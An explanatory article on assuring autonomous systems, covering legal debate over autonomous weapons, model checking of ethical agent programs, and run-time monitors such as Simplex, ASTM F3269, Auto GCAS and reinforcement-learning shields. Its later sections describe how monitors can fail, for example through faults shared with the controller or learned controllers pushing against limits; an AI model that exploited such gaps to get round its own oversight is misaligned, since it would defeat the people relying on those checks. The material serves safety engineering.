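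### Who weighs civilian lives against the target?

Proportionality raises a different problem, because better recognition doesn't determine how much weight to give the military advantage or the civilian harm. Sharkey divides the problem into an easy part, choosing the weapon and angle of attack that will hurt the fewest civilians, and a hard part, deciding whether the target is worth any civilian deaths at all. Arkin's governor does the easy part by searching through the options.

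Military advantage depends on the course of the war. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city brings a large advantage, while destroying the same launcher after it has run out of missiles may bring very little. The launcher could look the same from the attacking aircraft in both cases. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told* reports that experts told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that AI could not assess such complex context and probably never would. Three years of rapid progress have made that prediction hard to defend, but the point about context is stronger, since even a very capable system can't weigh facts that nobody has given it.

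Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that no rule requires a weapon to distinguish targets or calculate proportionality, and that only the effects of people's decisions to attack must satisfy the law. People can judge a target during planning and then decide in what circumstances to let a weapon operate.

The treaty's wording largely supports Roorda. It places the main duty to take precautions on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is less clear, because the treaty states only that this must happen if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If nobody is watching, a bus full of schoolchildren may stop beside the launcher without its presence becoming apparent to anyone. Roorda's argument is strongest when the attack soon follows the decision or when someone can still intervene.

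A commander can also make the judgement in advance and turn it into a constraint, such as "do not attack if anyone is visible within 200 metres of the vehicle, apart from its crew". Engineers can test that rule, but it protects only people the weapon can detect, and a camera can't confirm that a house is empty. The rule would also prevent some attacks that a commander could lawfully order. That caution is reasonable, but commanders may be tempted to relax the rule during a war.

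Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, objects that the law requires a person to consider whether a killing is justified, much as a trial requires a judge, even if a machine would reach the same result. A commander who approves attacks in a valley for two hours has exercised some judgment, but hasn't considered the particular people who will be there. Whether that is enough is a moral and legal question that tests of the weapon's error rate can't answer.

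In practice, the two camps often argue over how much a person must know at the time of the attack. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross jointly studied what type and degree of human control is needed in practice (SIPRI, 2020). They considered limits on the weapon, control over the environment, such as keeping civilians out, and supervision by a person who can intervene. Engineers can specify all of these, but only after someone has decided how much of each is enough.

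### Military policy and the UN talks

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

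The directive also has a requirement that is close to an authorised power. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for input. A tester can check this requirement, but the word "appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "careful" is in traffic law. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

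The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called ASIMOV in 2024 to create quantitative benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Its contractors use simulated scenarios. A scale of difficulty could help testers avoid approving a weapon that had been tested only on easy cases.

Such a scale would have to rank very different problems. One scenario might have two civilians beside a launcher that is about to fire, and another twenty civilians beside an empty launcher, seen in a poor camera image. A team can count the civilians and measure image quality, but people have to decide how much each should add to the score. If officers and lawyers ranked the same scenarios differently, an average score would hide their disagreement. A high readiness score would also be weak evidence of readiness for situations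 unlike those in the simulator.

Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. It makes named senior officers responsible for how their parts of the organisation use AI, and it requires project teams to assess ethical risks during development. Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. In *Aspiration vs reality*, a House of Lords committee called for working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. The government had argued that a narrow definition could soon become outdated and get in the way of international talks. It rejected the recommendation, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024). Without any definition, a project team can't be sure whether a policy on autonomous weapons applies to its design, though a narrow definition does carry the risk the government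 described.

Countries are still negotiating international rules on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a presentation from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, traces the talks to November 2013, when the parties to a UN treaty on conventional weapons agreed to hold them. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The UN Secretary-General later called for a binding treaty by 2026.

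In September 2025, 39 of the treaty's parties declared that the negotiators' draft was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". The draft would ban weapons that can't comply with the law and restrict the rest by target, duration and area. The negotiators' mandate runs until the treaty's review conference, due in November 2026. The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

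## Can a machine's decisions be proved to follow its rules?

Arkin's team demonstrated its ethical governor in simulation, one scenario at a time, which is weak evidence about untested scenarios. Model checking can give stronger evidence because it searches every state a program can reach instead of a sample. But the search finishes only if the number of states is finite and not too large. A whole aircraft doesn't meet that condition, since its position and speed vary continuously and the wind is unpredictable. Engineers who want a proof about a machine's decisions therefore put the decision-making in a small, separate program.

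### A small program that decides

Fisher, Dennis and Webster presented this approach in *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013), when they saw an urgent need for ways to certify such machines. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes it in detail. A control system handles the continuous work, such as steering, and a separate program, the agent, makes the high-level choices. Software between them turns measurements into plain statements. For example, the control system may store a vehicle's exact coordinates, while the agent needs to know only whether the vehicle is close enough to where it should be.

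The agent usually follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Its beliefs are statements, possibly wrong, about itself and its surroundings. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. A programmer also writes plans, each specifying what to do about a goal when the agent has certain beliefs.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, give the example of a rover that patrols a radioactive waste store and takes readings at set points. When its sensors detect something ahead on the way from point A to point B, the agent gains the belief that there is an obstacle and goes to C instead. An engineer can read the belief and the plan to see why the rover turned. A neural network may still interpret the camera images, but it doesn't choose the route. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using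 Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends this division for any safety-critical system, with learned components confined to jobs such as recognising objects, where logical rules are hard to write.

Being able to read the machine's reasons matters because the same action can have different causes. A car may exceed the speed limit because it has the wrong value for the limit, or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. A record of its speed would look the same in both cases, but only the first requires fixing the map or the sign reader.

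### Reactions, rules and principles

That example comes from *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020), which divides an autonomous system into three layers so that an authority can ask for suitable evidence about each.

| Layer | What it does | Aircraft example | Evidence that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds to the surroundings from moment to moment | Autopilot | Tests, proofs that the controls stay stable, model checking of simplified versions |
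| Rules | Follows written rules in normal situations | Rules of the air | Model checking, theorem proving, automatic analysis of the code, tests |
| Principles | Chooses what to do when no rule fits or a rule should give way | Airmanship | Model checking of the agent's program, and little else so far |

Suppose a drone is about to crash and can reach only a town or an unpopulated area behind a virtual fence that it must not cross. The rules layer would stop the drone from crossing the fence, keeping it over the town. The principles layer is there to identify crossing the fence as the better option. A robot vacuum cleaner hardly needs a principles layer, because switching itself off is an adequate response to almost any problem.

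The law may not allow a principle to override a rule. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not let drivers break the speed limit even to save a life, on the grounds that speeding would endanger someone else's.

To find properties worth proving, Fisher and colleagues suggest starting with what examiners check before they license a person for the same job. But examiners assume some abilities without testing them, such as a pilot's ability to notice that a wing has come off, and a program won't detect that unless someone has thought to include it. A property can also be too easy to satisfy. An air traffic system could keep all aircraft apart by never letting any take off, so the requirement has to specify how much traffic the system must handle.

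### How the search works

A model checker works on a model made of states, with arrows showing which state can follow which and labels showing what is true in each. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a common method. The checker turns the opposite of the desired property into a machine that accepts only runs that violate the property, then searches for a run that both the model and this machine allow. If it finds one, it prints the run as a counterexample. If it finishes without finding one, the property holds in every run of the model.

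For an agent, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues change the property itself. With G for "at every moment", as in the traffic formulas, and B for "the agent believes", the change looks like this:

```
about the world:   G ¬bad       nothing bad ever happens
about the agent:   G B(¬bad)    the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening
```

Engineers would need a model of the world to check the property about the world, and that model would contain hidden assumptions about wind, traffic and people. They can check the property about the agent by giving it every possible combination of incoming information and seeing what it does. This result holds whatever the outside conditions, but it covers only the agent's decisions and not their effects.

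One property in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* requires that if a robot searching collapsed buildings believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them. A robot that keeps intending to free someone but never manages it satisfies this property, so engineers need separate evidence that the robot can lift rubble.

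Most model checkers examine a simplified description of a program, which may differ from the program itself. The tool used in most of this work, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent's own code on a modified version of Java that can back up and try every alternative. This is much slower, but it removes the risk of missing an error because the description doesn't match the program.

### Where should the aircraft land?

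In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) applied the method to an unmanned aircraft with an agent named ETHAN. They assumed that engineers had already verified or tested how the aircraft behaves in normal flight. ETHAN handles exceptional situations, in which a separate planner proposes several courses of action and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate.

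Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, restate the two definitions on which the agent relies. An ethical principle, written Eφ, means that the agent treats it as unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. Here φ is a statement such as "no people are harmed". An ethical policy is a finite set of principles with a ranking:

```
Pol = ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩
```

𝔼 is the set of principles, and ≥ ranks every pair of them, with ties allowed. Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is no more unethical than violating φ₂. The notation is easy to misread, because the principle at the top of the ranking is the *least* serious one to violate. The aircraft's policy is:

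```
do not damage property > do not damage self > do not harm animals > do not harm people
```

Every policy also contains an empty principle above all the others, which no plan can violate. Violating any real principle therefore counts as worse than violating none. The agent then prefers plans that violate fewer and less serious principles.

In the test case, the aircraft must make an emergency landing, and the planner can offer up to four places:

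| Plan | Principle it violates |
|---|---|
| Land in an empty field | None |
| Land in a field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Land on an empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Land in a field with people in it | Do not harm people |

Dennis and Fisher used model checking to examine the agent's choice for any combination of these plans. There are 15 combinations with at least one plan in them, and the policy sorts them into three groups:

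| What the planner offers | Combinations | Where the policy sends the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The empty field, with or without other places | 8 | The empty field |
| No empty field, but the power lines, the road or both | 6 | The power lines or the road, which rank equally |
| Only the field with people | 1 | The field with people |

According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), the model checker established that if the agent selects a plan that violates a principle, it does so only because all the other available plans are worse. Since the road and the power lines tie, "at least as bad" is more accurate than "worse".

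This guarantee rules out a coding error that would send the aircraft into a crowd when a road was free. But "worse" means worse according to the policy and the planner's labels, and those labels can miss risks. For example, the planner labels the power lines only as a threat to property, although a cable could easily wreck the aircraft too. The agent can also land in the field with people without breaking the guarantee if that field is the only place on the list.

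### Robots beside a hole

Alan Winfield and colleagues in Bristol tried a similar idea on e-pucks, which are very small, simple wheeled robots. Some of the e-pucks played the part of humans. Another had to reach a target without falling into a hole while the "humans" moved towards the hole. Before each move, this robot simulated its possible actions and scored the result of each for itself and for every "human". In a simplified version of the scoring, safety counted as 0, a collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10. If all actions were equally safe for the "humans", the robot carried on towards its target. Otherwise, it could drive into the path of a "human" to make that "human" turn away.

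With one "human", the robot saved it every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in only 9%. The outcome depended largely on which one moved first and whether the robot had time to reach them.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, then rebuilt the experiment as a program that AJPF could check. They replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each "human" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. AJPF confirmed that the robot always reached its target. It could not confirm that the "humans" stayed out of the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the one in danger. It did confirm a weaker property, that if the robot believed that a "human" was in danger and that it had a safe path to that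 "human", it would never come to believe that the "human" had fallen in.

A second tool calculated probabilities for the same grid. One "human" never fell in, while the other fell in with a probability of 0.71875.

| Result with two "humans" | Physical robots | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one stays out of the hole | About 58% of runs | Always |
| Both stay out | 9% of runs | About 28% of runs |

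Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid. Luckcuck calls this kind of mismatch between a design-time model and the world the "reality gap". Crude models can still be useful for finding faults. Luckcuck cites a study in which a simple simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test.

The grid also exposed a weakness in the design. At the start nobody was next to the hole, so the robot moved to the far corner, the safe square closest to its target. By the time both "humans" were in danger, the hole was between the robot and one of them. Each choice followed the priorities, but because the robot looked only one action ahead, it could move into a position from which every later choice was bad.

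Dennis and colleagues also checked the decision-making program without any grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. In all 65,536 (2¹⁶) cases, the program chose an action that put a human in the hole only if every other action would do the same. This result doesn't depend on the crude grid, but it doesn't show how many people the robot would save. It applies to the rebuilt program, which ranked outcomes strictly, whereas the program on the e-pucks added up weighted scores.

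A later experiment used Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as test rules, despite their known flaws. A robot had to choose where to intercept a person walking towards danger. The checker tried every way two or three candidate tasks could compare under the laws. It confirmed that the robot selected a task that broke the third law, on protecting itself, only when every alternative broke the first or the second. In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher stress that this did not validate the laws themselves, since nobody had asked whether the people concerned would want a robot to follow them.

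### Five minutes on the kitchen floor

The agents so far choose among options as they arise. A care robot with SLEEC rules needs a different check, which tests whether its design can ever break a rule. Calinescu and colleagues describe how SLEEC-TK, the tool that compares such rules in pairs, checks a design drawn in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. The tool translates the diagram into the same kind of process as the rules, with an event named "tock" for each tick of the clock. It then searches for a run of the design that the rule forbids.

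The usual definitions of conformance don't suit these rules because they don't distinguish what a robot does for its job from what it does to observe its surroundings. For example, a rule that applies above a certain temperature doesn't require the robot to carry a thermometer if it can get the reading elsewhere. The tool therefore uses a definition that treats the rule's measures, such as whether the user assents, differently from its events.

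For the design that lets the robot finish its current task before it reacts to an emergency, the tool found a run that breaks the four-minute limit in R3, the fall rule. The counterexample is shown here with each tock as a minute:

| Minute | Events in the counterexample | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MealTime, userOccupied.false, InformUser | The robot tells the user that it is time to eat |
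| 1 | FetchingIngredients, HumanOnFloor | The robot starts fetching ingredients, and the user falls |
| 4 | AbandonFetchingIngredients | The robot stops fetching |
| 6 | humanAssents.true, CallEmergencySupport | The user assents, and the robot calls for help |

The call comes five minutes after the fall, one minute late. The trace is more useful to the engineers than a failed test would be, because it shows where the time went. The robot took three minutes to stop fetching and another two to get the user's assent. A design that saved one minute would conform to R3, but the user would still lie on the floor for four minutes before the call. The engineers have to decide whether to aim for the four-minute limit or for the fastest call the robot can make.

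Once a design passes, other tools can generate the robot's code from it, so engineers don't have to translate the verified diagram by hand. The check can't find faults in the rule itself, so it would not reveal R3's fault with unconscious users.

### How a verified agent can still go wrong

False beliefs are the most obvious danger. Suppose the aircraft's camera software misses people lying in a field's long grass and reports that the field is empty. The agent chooses the field and hits them, even though every property the model checker confirmed still holds. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher proposed giving each ethical concern, such as safety or privacy, its own component for gathering evidence, and verifying these components separately from the program that weighs the results. This would at least show where evidence is missing. But they found such components largely unexplored. Simulation can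 predict a collision, but it is little help in predicting a loss of autonomy.

The list of plans may also be incomplete. If the planner doesn't propose a wide, deserted beach nearby, the agent can't choose it. The e-puck robot evaluated moves all over its small arena, but a later version on humanoid robots evaluated only a sample of options, for practical reasons. By 2018, the Bristol researchers were working on an ethical component that could request more options when the first ones were poor, although an aircraft losing height has limited time for such requests.

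The ranking itself can be wrong. An engineer who took ">" to mean "more important than" might enter the aircraft's policy in reverse order. The checker would then correctly confirm that the agent protects property before people. Fisher and colleagues describe model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out" for this reason. The emergency-landing test is a good defence against this mistake, because anyone can see that the aircraft should land on the road rather than in the crowd. It works less well for rankings that people disagree about.

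Finally, the number of states grows quickly. The program with four actions and four outcomes had 65,536 combinations to check. Adding a fifth action would raise that to about a million, and adding a fifth outcome as well would raise it to about 34 million. Engineers can check agents one at a time and combine the results by logical argument, which helps when several robots work together. They can also run the checks before the machine goes into use, so a slow search doesn't slow the machine. That advantage disappears if the rules or the surroundings change during operation. In 2020, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* reported that model checkers could not handle such changes in real time.

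### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher have more doubts about the policy than about the size of the search. Their 2024 paper describes a smart home that could turn on the lights and tell people to leave. They programmed it with the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. The principle permits such an action only if, among other conditions, the good outweighs the bad and the bad is not the means of achieving the good.

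When a fire broke out at night, the house should have turned on the lights and evacuated everyone. The designers gave the lights being on a value of −1, for the electricity, and people being safe a value of +10, so the total was positive. But people needed the lights on to see their way out, which made a slightly bad consequence the means of a good one. The principle therefore ruled out the evacuation, and would have done so even if the value of safety had been raised to 1,000.

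The designers found the fault when they tried to verify that the house would always evacuate its occupants in a fire, day or night. A test at noon might well have missed it, because nobody needs the lights in daylight.

Having stakeholders approve the values and their order may not prevent such problems, as many people hope it will. Dennis and Fisher point out that this example looked simple enough to approve, and that many people would have missed the consequence. The designers missed it, and the researchers who built the system could not at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, which would take it out of the chain that leads to safety. That fixes the problem in the house, but the result depends on how the designer describes each effect, and a designer could excuse a much worse harm by listing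 it as a side effect.

Dennis and Fisher conclude that engineers need to check both that the program applies its ethical theory correctly and that the theory gives the right answer in particular scenarios, such as a fire at night. The scenario checks are close to validation, and they work only when people agree on the answer. They don't claim to have found the right approach, and they ask other researchers for a more systematic list of properties to check.

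### When a language model makes the choice

BDI agents are still in use. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses one for a robot's safety function and checks the agent with AJPF. A safety function has a narrower job than a mission planner, which helps keep the number of states down.

A large language model is much harder to check, because nobody wrote its plans and its possible answers are too numerous to list. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes two ways to apply model checking. Engineers can build the states from a plan that the language model has written, and check that plan. Or they can define the states beforehand and treat the language model as a component that might give any of the answers they allow for. The second kind of proof holds whichever of those answers the language model gives, but it is a proof about the program around the language model. The property being checked fails if any permitted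 answer leads to harm, however unlikely that answer is. Another kind of model checking calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state, but it needs a believable probability for each answer.

In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use language models to work out what a piece of software is supposed to do and plan how to divide up the search. A conventional model checker then checks each part up to a fixed depth. They tested this on operating-system and compiler code written by language models, and on established software libraries. They report that it lets the checker handle much larger programs. The method eases the growth in the number of states, and the language model can't declare a program correct on its own. But if the language model misunderstands what the software is for, the checker may correctly confirm the wrong property.

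## Can constraints be enforced while the system runs?

Model checking works best on small programs with explicitly written plans. Many controllers that engineers would like to use, such as a neural network that flies an aircraft, aren't like that. Engineers can leave such a controller unverified and add a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the system's actions as it runs and can block or replace them. They then need to verify only the monitor and whatever takes over when it intervenes.

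### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which got its name in 1998. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its parts. In a driverless delivery van, they might look like this:

| Part | What it does | In the van | Verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Does the job | A neural network steers and sets the speed | No |
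| Backup controller | Keeps the machine safe | A short program brakes until the van stops | Yes |
| Monitor | Checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe | Compares the van's speed with the distance to the nearest obstacle | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on the commands of one controller | Connects the network or the short program to the brakes | Yes |

Unlike the primary controller, the backup only has to stop the van, not deliver parcels, so it can be simple enough to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof, and the primary controller can even be a person.

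A monitor and a backup add cost and parts that can fail, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against them where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### The last moment to switch

A monitor that waits for a violation acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but is certain to. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still reach safety. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the set of states from which the backup can always reach safety, and the edge of that region is the switching point.

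For a van approaching a wall, the edge takes a few lines to derive. A van at speed *v* that brakes at a rate *b* stops after a distance of *v*²/(2*b*). At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. But a monitor that checks the van at intervals of *Δ* seconds has to allow for what the network might do before the next check. At worst, the network accelerates at the van's maximum rate *a* for the whole interval, so the monitor may leave it in control only if the distance *d* to the wall satisfies:

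```
d ≥ vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/(2b)
```

If *a* is 2 m/s² and the monitor checks ten times a second, the van must start braking about 43 metres from the wall. If it checks once a second, the distance rises to about 69 metres. These distances follow from the safe-distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, with a stationary car in front. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general margin, which depends on how fast the system's state can change and the time between checks.

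An aircraft near a mountain is harder to describe in one formula. Its monitor can simulate the backup instead. Let φ(*t*, *x*) be the state that the aircraft reaches if the backup takes over in state *x* and flies for *t* seconds. Let *C* be the states that satisfy the constraint, and *B* a smaller set, inside *C*, in which the backup can keep the aircraft indefinitely. Then *x* is recoverable if:

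```
φ(t, x) is in C for every t from 0 to T,  and  φ(T, x) is in B
```

Before passing on a command, the monitor predicts the state the command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over from the present state, which is recoverable because the monitor checked it one step earlier. As long as the aircraft starts in a recoverable state, it never leaves *C*.

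The argument depends on an accurate simulation. Small errors grow as the forecast gets longer, so engineers want *B* to be large and quick to reach. For a simple machine, they can calculate the whole recovery region in advance instead of running simulations during operation, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this becomes unmanageable for complex machines.

Checking every plan in operation also means that the backup no longer has to be proved safe. If it fails to produce a safe new plan, the machine can follow the last plan that passed. In a case study in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to keep groups of F-16s apart. The networks sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision.

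A sudden switch to the backup controller can be rough on passengers and machinery, so some monitors intervene gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blends the pilot's command with the backup's. The backup's share is zero in ordinary flight and rises to one as the aircraft nears the edge of the states it can recover from. The researchers tested the system on a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on acceleration, altitude and location. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the system enforced all of them. However, a neural network might push against the limits in ways that no human test pilot would try.

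### Aviation's standard

The standards body ASTM published F3269, a standard for this approach in unmanned aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), gives makers an alternative when they can't produce the evidence required by DO-178C. For example, they can use car components with a long service record, or software whose source code they can't obtain. The standard also aims to let them upgrade the unverified function after certification with little further approval work. One appendix works through an example of an autopilot that uses machine learning.

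*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explained the revision while ASTM's members were voting on it. The monitor, switch and recovery function (the standard's name for the backup) must meet the assurance level that the unverified function would have needed. If a neural network does a level A job, for example, all three must reach level A. They still take less work to verify because they are simpler than the network.

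The maker must also show that at every speed, height and other condition in which the unverified function will operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the maker must develop it or forbid operation in those conditions. If the recovery function can't handle strong crosswinds, the aircraft mustn't fly in them, even if the neural network can.

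### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16s since 2014. It monitors the pilot, continually predicting the path the aircraft would take if recovery began now and comparing that path with a digital terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

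In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked doing no harm as the system's first requirement, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and pilots can switch it off. The ranking makes sense because pilots have to be willing to leave the system on. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots disable it. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that the system should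 act only in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system pulled up 1,670 times without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the statistics used earlier for flight hours, that supports a claim of fewer than about one failure in 560 activations, at least in conditions like those of the tests. An undated count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The count leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent, but it is still much stronger evidence than a simulation. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also begin fitting the system to two types of jet.

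The constraint that Auto GCAS enforces has advantages that most ethical constraints lack. Everyone agrees that the aircraft should not hit the ground, the terrain is fixed and mapped, and one manoeuvre is nearly always the right response.

### Shields for machines that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers can discourage dangerous actions by subtracting points for them, but the program may still take them. Suppose a warehouse robot gains two points by taking a shortcut past a staircase and loses 100 points if it falls, which happens once in 100 trips. The average loss is one point per trip, less than the two points gained, so the robot learns to take the shortcut.

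A shield removes such actions before the robot chooses. To build one, engineers need a model of what each action might lead to. They start with every state that satisfies the constraint and delete any state in which every available action could lead outside the set. They repeat this until no such state remains. The shield then permits an action only if all its possible results are in the remaining set.

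Suppose the corridor to the staircase has three squares, A, B and C, with C next to the top step. Standing on C breaks no rule, but the floor there is wet, so the robot may slide down the stairs whatever it tries to do. The engineers therefore delete C. They keep B, where the floor is dry and the robot can go back to A. When the robot is on B, the shield removes "forward" and leaves "wait" and "back".

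This applies the Simplex condition to a list of actions. It has the same weakness, since a shield will let the robot walk onto the floor at C if its model wrongly shows that floor as dry. Hobbs and colleagues also note that researchers are still working out how best to include a shield in training. A robot that has always had a shield may never learn what to avoid, so removing the shield later could be more dangerous than never having used one.

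### A supervisor for norms

Arkin's ethical governor applies the same idea to the laws of war, blocking attacks they forbid. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* applies it to the nine rules for a robot that takes patients through exercises. Its system, SLEEC@run.time, turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising", works out which obligations the rules impose, and sends them to the robot, which puts them ahead of its planned tasks.

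The researchers generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions and worked out from the rules what the robot should do in each. The system chose the expected obligation every time. The robot received it after 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most.

These results verify the software but don't validate the rules. Under the exercise rule, the robot shows a resting patient the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead, and if it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to continue. The robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse if the patient has physical problems, but only if the patient also did too few repetitions and has already been encouraged. A patient who is in pain but has finished every repetition therefore gets the next exercise, and a test case based on the rule would count that as correct. The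 researchers chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they expect the robot's ordinary program to handle severe problems.

Four experts reviewed the rules and suggested improvements, such as asking permission to leave the door open when the room is too warm. All four worked in computing-related fields and had published on SLEEC methods. They were well placed to spot a badly formed rule, but a nurse or a patient might have been more likely to ask about the pain.

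The sensing was also simulated. A test program supplied each condition directly, so the system didn't have to recognise a tired patient from camera images. The researchers ran the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype didn't yet implement time limits. The 76 milliseconds also excludes the time a robot needs to stop what it is doing. In the kitchen example, the care robot took three minutes to stop fetching ingredients, so the software delay hardly mattered.

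In 5,500 further tests on artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses made evaluation take about four times as long. The delay is tolerable for rule sets of realistic size. Sets of up to about 300 clauses took less than 300 milliseconds, and a set about as large as the biggest in an earlier collection took 15 milliseconds.

### When one fault disables both

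In theory, a monitor can be very effective. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in 10,000. If the two fail independently, dangerous errors get through at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours.

Now suppose that a share *c* of the controller's errors come from a fault that also disables the monitor, such as a failed sensor that both of them use. The monitor misses all of those errors, and it misses its usual share *m* of the rest:

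```
combined rate = 10⁻³ × (c + (1 − c) × m)
```

| Share of errors with a common cause | Rate per hour if the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 | Rate per hour if it misses 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

If only 1% of the errors have a common cause, the combined rate is about 100 times worse than the independent figure, which in aviation is the difference between the limit for a hazardous failure and the limit for a major one. A monitor ten times better would make almost no difference, because it can't detect the errors that make up nearly all of the remainder. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would require that no more than about one error in a million have a common cause, and no feasible test would confirm that.

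The figures are invented, but shared faults are a practical concern. After a Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence. He explained in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it couldn't have helped if that computer had failed.

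SLEEC@run.time is more exposed to the robot's faults because it relies on the robot's own perception for information and on the robot to carry out its commands. If the robot's camera software misses a person on the floor, SLEEC@run.time won't apply its rules about falls.

Separate sensors and data checks both help. F3269 requires checks on any unassured data before the monitor uses it, and Auto GCAS won't act if a system that supports it has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But when a camera misses a person, its picture may look normal, so a data check would find no fault.

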